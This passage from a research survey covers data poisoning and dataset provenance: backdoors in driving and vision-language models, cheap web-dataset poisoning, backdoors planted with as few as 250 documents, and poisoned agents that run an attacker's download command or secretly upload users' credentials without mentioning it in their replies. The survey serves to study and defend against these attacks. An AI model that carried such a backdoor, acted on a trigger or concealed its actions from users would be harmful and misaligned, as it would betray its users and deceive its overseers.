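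Parsons and Li added their trigger digitally and left a physical test to future work. The consequences on a road would also vary. A planner may still brake for a pedestrian misclassified as a car, but missing the pedestrian, as the detector did in 26 per cent of cases, is more obviously dangerous.

### Dangerous advice from a driving language model

Some experimental cars use a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to choose an action such as slowing down. A conventional planner turns that action into steering and braking. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained such models to output "brake suddenly" or "accelerate suddenly" when a chosen everyday object was in view.

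The attacker here supplies the whole model and controls all of its training. Ni and colleagues used an image editor that follows written instructions to add the object to 3,000 nuScenes images, and a language model to rewrite the normal answers. They trained the model on each edited image and its rewritten answer, along with the original image and its normal answer. When they left out the originals, the model gave the dangerous advice on nearly every image, with or without the object.

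The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5, one of the two models tested. False activations are ordinary images on which the model recommended the attacker's action.

| Trigger object | Braking: success | Braking: false activation | Acceleration: success | Acceleration: false activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 89.3% | 3.7% | 87.6% | 1.6% |
| Balloon | 80.4% | 0.3% | 89.5% | 1.1% |
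| Football | 70.5% | 1.1% | 65.2% | 0.5% |
| Rose | 67.6% | 1.9% | 70.1% | 1.8% |
| Fire hydrant | 65.3% | 0.9% | 57.8% | 2.1% |

The other model, MiniGPT-4, gave the attacker's advice on 57 to 79 per cent of images with a trigger. The same editor had added the objects to these test images, so the models could have learned to recognise the editor's traces instead of the objects. That is unlikely for the balloon, because LLaVA-1.5 recommended sudden acceleration on 92 per cent of 100 real photographs of people with balloons.

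The paper's introduction gives a false activation rate of 0.3 per cent for the attack that pairs a balloon with acceleration, but the main results give 1.1 per cent. If a car consulted the model once a second and the errors were independent, the higher rate would produce a false instruction to accelerate about every 90 seconds, and the lower rate about every five and a half minutes. Either rate would soon show up in a test drive, although the model's scores on two standard question-answering tests hardly changed.

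Further training on 3,000 clean driving images cut the attack's success rate to about zero in tests with the football. Ni and colleagues consider this too much work for companies that rely on other people's models. But 3,000 images seems a modest number for a carmaker, and a developer that adapts a purchased model to its own cars might do this training anyway.

### Models that choose the car's path

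End-to-end systems use a single model to plan the car's path from sensor data. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) describes a backdoor in such a system. The poisoned car suddenly turns left when several nearby cars follow certain paths. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker has to coordinate several drivers but doesn't have to keep a sticker in the camera's view.

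Other developers add a world model, a network that predicts how the scene in front of the car will change, and the planner works from that prediction. *BadDreamer* (2026) poisons the world model, so a planner whose own training was not poisoned can still act on a false prediction. For example, if the predicted scene omits a pedestrian, the planner may not steer around that person.

In a car built from separate modules, a backdoor in the lane detector does not affect the pedestrian detector. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that vision-language models lack this separation because they process sensor data and control logic together. The paper uses graffiti and text in more than one language as triggers, and describes backdoors in these driving agents as still largely unexplored.

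### From recorded data to the road

The main experiments differ in how close they came to a working car.

| Study | Share of training data poisoned | Physical trigger | Did a vehicle act on the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 0.6–2.8% | Cones on a road | Yes, a test vehicle |
| Messaoud and colleagues | 5% | None, recorded traffic | No |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues | 15% | Plate on a real car | No |
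| Parsons and Li | 0.5% | None, points added digitally | No |
| Ni and colleagues | Attacker trains the model | Real objects in photographs | No |

None of the five used a production car in public traffic. A driving simulator could fill part of that gap at no risk. *SteerVLA* (2026) and *Commit2Drive* (2026), which present research models that combine language with driving, already test ordinary performance in a simulator called CARLA. The model controls a simulated car, and each action changes what its camera shows next. Researchers could use the same set-up to test whether a poisoned model recovers from one bad decision or crashes.

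### Where driving data loses its origin

Driving data usually starts with a good record of its origin, because the company operating the car knows where and when it drove. Each nuScenes scene, for example, is a 20-second recording from a known city. The record of origin gets worse as other people and programs turn the recordings into training examples.

People, often at another company, label much of the camera and lidar data. Han and colleagues describe this outsourcing as common among self-driving car developers and treat the labelling company as a possible attacker. If that company returns only the finished labels, the developer can't tell who drew a particular lane line, or whether one worker drew all the wrong ones.

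Programs produce other labels. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how researchers add written descriptions to existing driving logs to train models that use language. *SteerVLA* generates such descriptions from the boxes around nearby vehicles, giving each vehicle's position, direction and speed. Any error in a box then carries over into a fluent sentence that doesn't show who drew the box.

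A model trained on simulated driving can still depend on unknown data, even though the simulator records the position of every object and no outsider labels the data. *Commit2Drive* learned to drive from 950 simulated clips, but it contains a vision network and a language model that other organisations had already trained. The part that plans the car's path started from the published parameters of MindDrive, another driving model. As with the downloaded road-sign network, the parameters do not show which examples produced them.

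### Would anyone notice poison in a closed dataset?

Alina Oprea, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who helped to develop the TRIM defence, gave the main reason to doubt that these attacks would work in practice. She said in The Economist's *It doesn’t take much to make machine-learning algorithms go awry* (2023) that safety-critical systems usually train on closed datasets that people curate and label, where poison would be noticed.

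Parsons and Li accept part of this argument. They write that companies that collect and label their own driving data control the labels tightly, leaving an attacker no natural way to alter them. This counts against the first attack by Han and colleagues and the one by Chaturvedi and colleagues, because both require false labels.

Outside labelling weakens the argument, because a contractor can have access to a dataset that is closed to the public. The chance of catching false labels depends on how many labels the developer checks. Suppose a contractor returns 20 images with false lane lines. If the developer rechecks a random 5 per cent of all images, there is a 36 per cent chance that it sees none of the 20 (0.95²⁰). If it rechecks 10 per cent, the chance falls to 12 per cent. A reviewer who found just one would probably correct it as an ordinary mistake, but a reviewer who found three or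 four, each beside a pair of cones, would have much more reason to suspect tampering.

Human checking also offers less protection when the label is correct or when no person made it. The photographs that change when shrunk have labels that match what a labeller sees at full size. In trajectory data, the label is a recorded movement, so no person assigns it.

Parsons and Li suggest that an attacker could poison a model without tampering with the dataset directly, by placing an object on cars that a company's recording vehicles are likely to pass. The company would then collect the poisoned data itself, with an accurate record of where it came from. This would be hard on a large scale. Poisoning half a per cent of a million frames would take 5,000 frames, and the attacker can't control which frames the company selects for training.

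Pretrained models are a more serious problem for the argument. A carmaker can inspect every image it collected and still inherit a backdoor from a supplier's model. Further training may remove the backdoor, as it did for Ni and colleagues, but a weakened backdoor survived partial retraining in the Swedish road-sign experiment.

Oprea's argument is therefore convincing for a company that records and labels its own data and trains its models from scratch, but much weaker for one that buys labels or builds on a downloaded model. Experiments on public datasets cannot show how many carmakers are in each group.

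### Comparing sensors and successive frames

A trigger in the data from only one sensor can work against a car's detector even when it combines cameras and lidar. Chaturvedi and colleagues put a trigger in the lidar data and left the camera images unaltered, and the attack still scored 95.9 per cent. *BadFusion* (2024) describes the reverse case, in which a trigger in the camera image changes the three-dimensional output of a combined detector.

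Combining sensors did not help because one network learned from both, using the same false labels. Its training data included clear photographs of cars with wrong boxes, so it learned to ignore the camera when the lidar trigger was present. Two separately trained detectors would give a better check, since the car could slow down whenever only one reported an obstacle. They would need labels from different sources, because otherwise a single dishonest labeller could poison both.

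Comparing successive frames has a similar weakness. The cones and the plate stay in view as the car approaches, so the same error can recur in every frame. A check for sudden changes might work better for lane detection. A real bend does not reverse between frames, so a car could discount lane lines that suddenly swing by 20 degrees.

Comparing successive frames could also expose poison before training. Only the last of the 20 frames in each TuSimple clip has labels. An attacker who edited only that frame would leave the cones missing from the 19 earlier ones. A developer could detect this mismatch automatically, but only with the whole clip, not just the labelled images.

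Researchers planted all the backdoors described here in models they had trained themselves. A real attack would be difficult to confirm after a crash. Investigators might establish that the lane detector had misread a bend, but unpoisoned detectors sometimes do that too. To tell whether the detector had been poisoned, they would need the training images, and if the fault lay in a pretrained model, the carmaker might never have had them.

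## Web-scale corpora and language models in security work, 2021 to 2026

A carmaker can inspect the images its own cars record, but developers of language models and general image models train on billions of web pages and pictures, too many for people to check, and anyone can publish some of them. Most poisoning studies assumed that an attacker could get bad examples into such a collection. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out two ways to do it and estimated the cost.

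### Buying lapsed web addresses

Many large image datasets contain the web addresses of images, not the images themselves. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion addresses, each with a caption, and anyone who wants to train on it has to download the images from those addresses. Publishing the images would take several hundred terabytes and could raise privacy and copyright problems.

The content at a listed address can change while the list stays the same. Website owners lease their domain names, and when a lease lapses, anyone can buy the name and put different images at the listed addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because later users download different images from the ones the dataset's compilers saw. The attacker can't change the captions, which are part of the list. The list doesn't record who owned each domain, so users can't trace the data's origin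 from it once a domain has a new owner.

An attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, about 41,000 images in the first dataset and 75,000 in the second, for no more than $60 a year. COYO-700M was vulnerable to the attack on the day it was released, because compiling it had taken nearly a year and some of the domains had already lapsed.

To test such an attack, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or one in 400,000, and trained an image model on it. They chose images whose domains an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. The model misclassified a target image in 60 per cent of cases. In a second test, the poison made a safety filter flag a target image as indecent more than 90 per cent of the time.

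The attack works only on people who download the images after an attacker has bought the domain. To count such downloads, the researchers bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets, served no images from them and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of earlier attacks and found none. The one suspicious domain in the CC3M dataset belonged to a speculator who had replaced the images with an advertisement.

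### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

The second route uses pages that an attacker can change only briefly. Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site but publishes complete copies, which developers use for training. In 2022 it copied the English edition twice a month, taking the articles in numerical order at a steady pace. Anyone could use the previous copy to predict when the next one would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour.

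An attacker can insert false text shortly before the snapshot. Even if an editor removes it an hour later, the snapshot still contains it. Carlini and colleagues studied 18 months of past edits and found that about a third of corrections took more than an hour. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English articles this way. The median for other languages was 8.2 per cent, and the highest was 25.3 per cent.

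These are estimates, since the researchers made no edits themselves. They concede that Wikipedia would probably block accounts or addresses long before anyone changed so many articles. An attacker targeting only a few articles would have a better chance and could try again if an editor removed the text too soon.

Wikipedia also makes up a much smaller share of training data than it once did. It supplied more than 75 per cent of the words used to train BERT, an early language model from Google, but 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent public collection.

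### Hashes and waiting periods

Carlini and colleagues proposed that dataset hosts publish a hash of each image next to its address, so that the download program can discard any image that has changed. By 2024, six datasets did this, including LAION-400M. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the most popular download program. COYO-700M had a looser hash that tolerates small changes to an image but can be fooled by an attacker. Three datasets released after the researchers' warning had no hashes.

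Exact hash checks also reject images that somebody has merely resized or recompressed. Of the 3.3 million original images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A developer who enforced the check would have lost 1.8 million images, nearly all of them probably harmless.

The researchers suggested that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order, or hold each copy back for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50 to 90 per cent. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness, but it is unclear whether the snapshots have changed since.

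Neither remedy works for the web as a whole, which has no trusted original to compare with and no editor who reviews every page.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

Earlier experiments on language models usually let the attacker control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the share matters. The AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the study jointly.

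The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a fixed trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

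The researchers measured success by perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is. At a perplexity of 50, each token is as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

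The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's, about 22 times as large a share, yet the effect was much the same. If the attacker had needed 0.1 per cent of the tokens, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of that length.

The poison rate is therefore a poor measure of how hard this attack is. Adding clean data lowers the rate, but the attacker still needs only 250 documents and has more places to put them. The guarantee from partition voting is at least stated in the relevant unit, the number of examples.

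The number of poisoned documents needed probably stays constant partly because the trigger never appears in clean text, so adding more clean text doesn't contradict the backdoor. By contrast, ordinary traffic data did contradict the car-position trigger that worked badly for Messaoud and colleagues. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may also offset the dilution because they learn from fewer examples.

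The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an existing chat model, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. When the number of poisoned examples stayed the same, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how often the attack succeeded.

### Limits of the 250-document result

Anthropic describes the backdoors in the study as simple and the behaviour they trigger as low-stakes. When a model produces gibberish, its user can see at once that something is wrong. Davies and Gal (2025), two of the study's authors, write in a summary of the same title that 250 documents are enough regardless of model size. The experiments support this only for models with up to 13 billion parameters, and leading models are far larger.

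Souly and colleagues also left open whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant. In a separate test, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

Experiments from 2026 suggest that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends heavily on the attacker's goal. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an agent, a model that can run commands on a computer, to steal its user's credentials. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 training runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, whatever the amount of clean data, and success became common at about 1,000. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of the 4,500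 examples (2 per cent) that teach a model to refuse harmful requests was enough for a success rate above 90 per cent.

In *SilentCall*, success near the threshold could also depend heavily on chance. Four runs there used the same numbers of poisoned and clean examples and differed only in their random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. Their success rates ranged from 23 to 99.7 per cent. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the successful backdoors also activated without the trigger, which would make them easy to discover.

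### Getting comments past the filters

An attacker who needs only 250 documents still has to get them into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely comments posted on other people's websites are to end up there. They copied pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most language-model training data, replaced real comments in the copies with poisoned ones, and ran the pages through the filters used to build Dolma 3.

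About 3.4 per cent of the pages had comments. The program that extracts text from a page kept 71.9 per cent of the poisoned comments, and 5.5 per cent of the remaining pages passed the filters. The overall chance is the product of the three:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which only about 6,300 would have a comment section to post in. The estimate assumes that every comment section accepts the comment and that nobody deletes it before the crawler arrives. Graf and colleagues did not test this on live websites, to avoid harming the sites' users.

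Once the program turns the page into plain text, the text no longer shows where the site's own article ends and visitors' comments begin. A developer who trusts a newspaper's website would then also be trusting its anonymous commenters. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before the conversion or filtering them separately.

The effect on finished models was modest. In one test, text promoting one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, made up 0.1 per cent of the training tokens. A model with 1.3 billion parameters then favoured the promoted company in 71.5 per cent of comparisons, up from 52.5 per cent without the poison. After ordinary training as an assistant, the figures were 54.0 per cent with the poison and 51.3 per cent without it. About 40 per cent of the effect remained in the smallest model, but less than 15 per cent remained in models with 709 million parameters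 or more.

### An agent that runs the attacker's command

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the attack aimed to produce an action instead of an opinion, and the effect did not fade. The researchers trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of which were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out computer tasks by typing commands. When the trigger was present, the agent was supposed to download and run a program from the attacker's website.

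They tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any folder path containing the name "anthropic", which might appear on that company's machines without the attacker's help. The table shows the share of tasks on which the finished agent gave the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size | Folder path | Rare characters |
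|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The 92.7 per cent result overstates the attack's reliability on any one attempt because it counts success in at least one of 32. The average chance per attempt could be as low as 8 per cent (1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93). But an agent in daily use may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

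The success rate depended heavily on the poison's wording. The successful documents looked like ordinary technical writing, such as change logs, and stated as fact that the folder path calls for the command. When the documents imitated conversations in which an assistant gave the command, the success rate on the largest model fell from 92.7 to 3.2 per cent. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way but does nothing to correct a false fact.

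Clean preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer, left this backdoor almost untouched, but it switched off a backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. Both studies used preferences about harmless answers from the same public dataset. The results may differ because that data is directly relevant to the second backdoor, which was planted among examples of refusals, but has little to do with the folder paths and commands involved in the first. Clean training is therefore most likely to help when it happens to cover the behaviour the attacker has changed, which the developer doesn't know in advance.

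The amount of poison was also far greater than 250 documents, since a rate of 0.1 per cent corresponds to about 500,000 documents here. With 2,500 documents and the rare characters as the trigger, the largest model gave the command on 1.4 per cent of tasks, in a single training run. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the data always changed together, and the experiment can't show which mattered.

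### Checking commands before they run

Hu and colleagues consider checking an agent's commands more practical than finding every poisoned document. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that does this for their credential-stealing agent. The agent behaved normally until the computer's date reached 2026. After that, it still did what the user asked, but on at least 99.6 per cent of requests it also uploaded the user's credentials. Its replies never mentioned the upload because the researchers had trained it on replies written for the clean version of each conversation.

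The monitor uses a small classifier to screen each command. If a command looks dangerous, a larger language model checks the conversation to determine whether the user's request justifies it. In a test on 10,007 commands, the recommended version caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of the harmless ones. At that rate, an agent that ran 1,000 harmless commands a day would set off about 17 false alarms daily.

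All the malicious commands in the test were the same upload, so the monitor's perfect detection of that upload is little evidence that it would detect other malicious commands. The monitor still suits a user who has downloaded a finished agent and has no access to its training data. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning, because the poisoned agents scored about as well as agents trained the same way on clean data.

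### Code suggestions and false threat reports

A fixed command is relatively easy to watch for, but a poisoned coding assistant could do subtler harm by adding a different security flaw to each program it helps write. Schuster and colleagues studied poisoned code completion in 2021, and Aghakhani and colleagues followed in 2024 with TrojanPuzzle, an attack on code-suggestion models. Hu and colleagues cite both but consider it an open question whether poisoned web text could plant such flexible behaviour as durably as a fixed command. A programmer who accepts a flawed suggestion sees only the code, with no link to the examples the model learned it from.

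Security teams also collect reports about new attacks and malicious programs, and store the findings in knowledge bases that other software can search. In 2021, Ranade and colleagues examined what happens when some of those reports are false. A false report might list a harmless internet address as hostile or blame an attack on the wrong program. If the knowledge base stores only the extracted claim, an analyst can't see that the claim came from a single anonymous post.

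A false report may survive data processing better than a gibberish trigger. When Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite poisoned text, it removed the gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. Their results also suggest that later training removes much of these claims' influence on a model. In a knowledge base, by contrast, a false entry stays until somebody deletes it.

None of these language-model experiments tested a system that looks for vulnerabilities or sorts security alerts. The backdoored malware classifiers are the closest comparison. Hu and colleagues describe coding agents as widely deployed in 2026 but give no figure. Programmers' use of these agents is also weak evidence of how many security teams rely on a model to dismiss alerts.

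### Poison Fountain

In January 2026, people who said they worked in the AI industry started Poison Fountain, a campaign to feed corrupted code to the crawlers that collect training data. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) describes the campaign's aim as weakening AI models by distorting their training data. The organisers asked website owners to add links that lead crawlers to the corrupted code. According to The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, the publication's source worked for a major US technology company and asked for anonymity.

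algernon (2026), a commenter on the forum Lemmy, called the project ineffective. It told website owners to store its responses, but a site that kept serving one stored response would give every crawler the same text. This is a reasonable objection, since developers commonly remove duplicate documents before training. It would not apply to a site that fetched new material for each visit.

The campaign also relied on the 250-document study, which is weak support for its aim. Souly and colleagues planted a response to one trigger phrase and left the model's ordinary behaviour intact. Poison Fountain is an attempt at indiscriminate poisoning, where the share of bad data still matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on different shares of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text.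 The results roughly fitted

relative increase in perplexity = C × (poison rate)^a

C and a are constants fitted to the results, and both changed with model size and training length. Cutting the poison to a hundredth would cut the damage to a tenth if a were 0.5, or to a ten-thousandth if a were 2. Either way, a fixed amount of poison does less harm as the clean data grows, whereas 250 documents with a trigger worked just as well in the larger collections.

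No one seems to have published a measurement of Poison Fountain's effect on any model. An outsider would struggle to measure it, because a developer may filter out the material without announcing it, and a model can be slightly worse at coding for many other reasons.

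## Relicensed, rewritten and distilled data, 2022 to 2026

Before web data reaches a developer, somebody may have relicensed it, merged it with other collections, paraphrased it, or replaced it with another model's output. Each step can hide where the data came from, but they affect poison differently. Relicensing leaves the examples unchanged, so any poison survives, while paraphrasing rewords them all and may destroy a backdoor.

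### New licences on old data

Data laundering, as Andy Baio uses the term, lets companies avoid accountability by using data that non-commercial organisations collected. In a related claim, artists who sued over the image generator Stable Diffusion alleged that Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, had funded the non-profit dataset behind the generator, according to Law360's *AI Models Link to Nonprofit Data Raises Fair Use Question*.

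Such use may be lawful. In 2023 the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the German non-profit behind LAION-5B, for including his work. *German Court Says LAION Didn’t Violate Copyrights* reports that LAION made unauthorised copies, but that the court allowed them because German law permits copying for scientific research. LAION gave the dataset away and no company controlled it, which weighed heavily in its favour.

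COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, took the ruling as confirmation that EU exceptions for data mining cover AI training. That slightly overstates the ruling, because the court decided the case on the research exemption and its remarks on data mining were only guidance. The ruling also concerned the organisation that compiled the dataset, not the companies that train on it. In the US, lawyers told Law360 that it was unclear whether commercial use of a non-profit's dataset would still count as fair use.

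Developers have a strong reason to rely on such exceptions. *AI needs better data than the law allows* (Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert, 2025) found that fewer than 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-5B, or at most about 500,000 of five billion, have a clear licence for unrestricted use. Keeping only those images would severely bias the dataset.

Licences give some idea of how well people keep track of data. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced 1,858 text datasets for fine-tuning language models back to their creators. GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code listed no licence for 69 to 72 per cent of them. They reduced that to about 30 per cent by searching the creators' own papers and pages. They called this a crisis in "license laundering".

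The audit also reports that the three sites described licences too permissively in 16 to 29 per cent of cases. This figure includes cases where a site listed no licence and the real one was restrictive. Hugging Face listed 122 datasets (7 per cent) as open to commercial use when their creators had allowed only non-commercial or academic use. Papers with Code did so for only seven datasets. Many of these errors seem accidental, since contributors often mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

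Lost sources are a greater poisoning concern than wrong licences. Mahari and colleagues found that a dataset's original sources often disappear after several rounds of merging and repackaging. Volunteers read about 500 academic papers to recover them, but could trace 7 per cent of the datasets only to undisclosed web pages.

Merging datasets keeps every poisoned example but lowers the poisoned share of the total. If a dataset of 10,000 documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the poison rate is 2.5 per cent. Merging it into a collection of ten million lowers the rate to about 0.0025 per cent. That would greatly weaken an attack that depends on the poison rate, but perhaps not a backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents.

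### Copies that outlive a withdrawn dataset

If a dataset turns out to contain poison, its creators can withdraw it. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examines how well withdrawal works, using image datasets that had been criticized over privacy. Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of celebrity photographs, in 2019. The researchers found that the original was still available from two archives, its images through five derived datasets, and models trained on it through 20 GitHub repositories.

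Microsoft had licensed the dataset only for non-commercial research, but only three of the 21 repositories with pretrained models that the researchers identified kept that restriction. The other 18 used licences that permit commercial use. ImageNet has a similar restriction. Representatives of Keras and PyTorch, two popular machine-learning libraries, suggested in online discussions that companies could generally use models trained on it, but would not give an official answer.

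Researchers also kept using the withdrawn data. In *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same group counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC, a set of videos recorded on Duke University's campus, after its removal. Use may have fallen since. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects that used MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the earlier 21. But that count came from a Google search for the dataset's name, which could easily have missed projects that used a renamed copy.

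Nobody withdrew these datasets because of poison, but a recall of poisoned data would probably face the same problem. Five of the MS-Celeb-1M derivatives were "cleaned" versions, from which other people had removed mislabelled or poor images. Such cleaning might catch false labels, but there is no obvious reason it would remove clean-label poison. A later user might also trust the cleaned copy more than the original.

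### Detecting text that somebody has rewritten

A company that paraphrases its training data makes the source much harder for outsiders to identify. Language models memorise some of their training text, so they usually have a lower loss on it than on similar unseen text. A rights holder can use this difference to test whether a model was trained on their work. The standard measure of the test's accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen training text has a lower loss than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 1 means the test ranks every pair correctly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

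Li and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the language model Llama-2 on Wikipedia articles and another on the same articles after GPT-4o had rewritten them in a lyrical style with vivid imagery. On the original articles, the test had an AUC of 1.000 for the first model and 0.539 for the second. When set to wrongly flag one in 20 unseen texts, the test identified every training article in the first model but only 4 per cent in the second, no better than random guessing. Four other tests had AUCs between 0.521 and 0.603 on the second model.

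A rights holder who knew the rewriting style could imitate it and test the model with the imitations. Li and colleagues designed a two-stage method that uses a second language model to help search for the style.

The search starts with 23 broad kinds of writing, such as lyrics, recipes and legal text. For each kind, the second model rewrites a few of the rights holder's texts and extracts a typical opening, such as "In the heart of" for lyrics. The method then rewrites the first sentences of other texts to match that opening, gives them to the suspect model, and measures how confidently the model continues. A model trained on lyrical rewrites should be more confident after a lyrical opening. The five kinds with the highest confidence get a full test, in which the second model rewrites both the rights holder's texts and the unseen ones. The method then selects the kind that best separates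 the two sets.

The second stage adds detail to the style instructions. The second model rewrites a text in the chosen style, and the suspect model continues from the first sentence of the rewrite. If the continuation has denser imagery than the rewrite, the second model might add "use vivid imagery" to its instructions. The method tries one change at a time and keeps it only if it improves the test result.

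This restored part of the lost signal. Averaged over several rewriting styles, the AUC of the loss test rose from 0.645 to 0.736 for Llama-2 and from 0.627 to 0.755 for Pythia, another language model. These averages aren't directly comparable with the 0.539 for the lyrical style alone. The gains were similar on discussions from the website Hacker News, where the AUC rose from 0.542 to 0.627 for Pythia.

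An AUC of 0.736 is too low to show that a company used one particular article, but it may be enough for a whole collection. At a false-alarm rate of one in 20, the improved test detected 27 per cent of Llama-2's training texts. A publisher with 1,000 articles in the training data could expect the test to flag about 270 of them, compared with about 50 if the company had used none. Because the method searches for the style that best separates the two sets, it could find a difference by chance. Li and colleagues checked this on a model that had trained on none of the texts, and the AUC stayed near 0.5.

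Li and colleagues studied unauthorised use, not poisoning, and none of their texts contained a backdoor. But an investigator checking whether a model had trained on a known poisoned document would probably face the same difficulty if someone had paraphrased the document first.

### What paraphrasing does to a backdoor

Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested rewriting as a defence against five backdoor attacks that make a chat model comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. Before fine-tuning, another language model rewrote every training example. In one version it only paraphrased. In the version they recommend, it also received harmless examples on similar subjects as a guide. The table gives the average success rate of the five attacks.

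| Model | No defence | Paraphrased | Rewritten with harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 76.5% | 50.3% | 31.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.1% | 37.7% | 30.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68.7% | 29.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.2% | 47.0% | 44.6% |
| Average | 74.6% | 41.0% | 30.7% |

Halloran and Bhatt prove that harmless examples make a harmless rewrite more likely, but not by how much. For Llama-3.1-8B the examples hardly helped, and on average nearly a third of attacks still succeeded. The defence adds little time, however. In one test it lengthened the whole process from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes, compared with almost 34 minutes for CleanGen, a rival defence that checks the model's words as it generates them.

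The paraphrase column is more relevant to laundered data, because someone who wants to hide copying has no reason to steer the rewriter towards safe answers. Paraphrasing roughly halved the success rate of these attacks, but the backdoor still worked two times in five.

Poison that depends on meaning is likely to last longer than poison that depends on exact wording, as Graf and colleagues found when they compared false claims with gibberish.

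### A preference hidden in numbers

Distillation, or training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), removes the original examples altogether. It is already common in public datasets. In Mahari and colleagues' audit, 45.5 per cent of the datasets restricted to non-commercial or academic use contained model-generated text.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers told a teacher model that it loved cats, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often said cats, although the word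 never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

The teacher's instruction slightly changes which digits it generates. Nief and colleagues cite later work in which the effect vanished when training skipped the digits on which teacher and student would have differed. This suggests why the two models need a common starting point. If the student began as a copy of the teacher, the adjustments that reproduce those digits may also reproduce the teacher's preference for cats. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect almost disappeared when Cloud and colleagues trained the model Qwen on numbers from GPT-4o.

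Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment and found further conditions. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters W₀ alone and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

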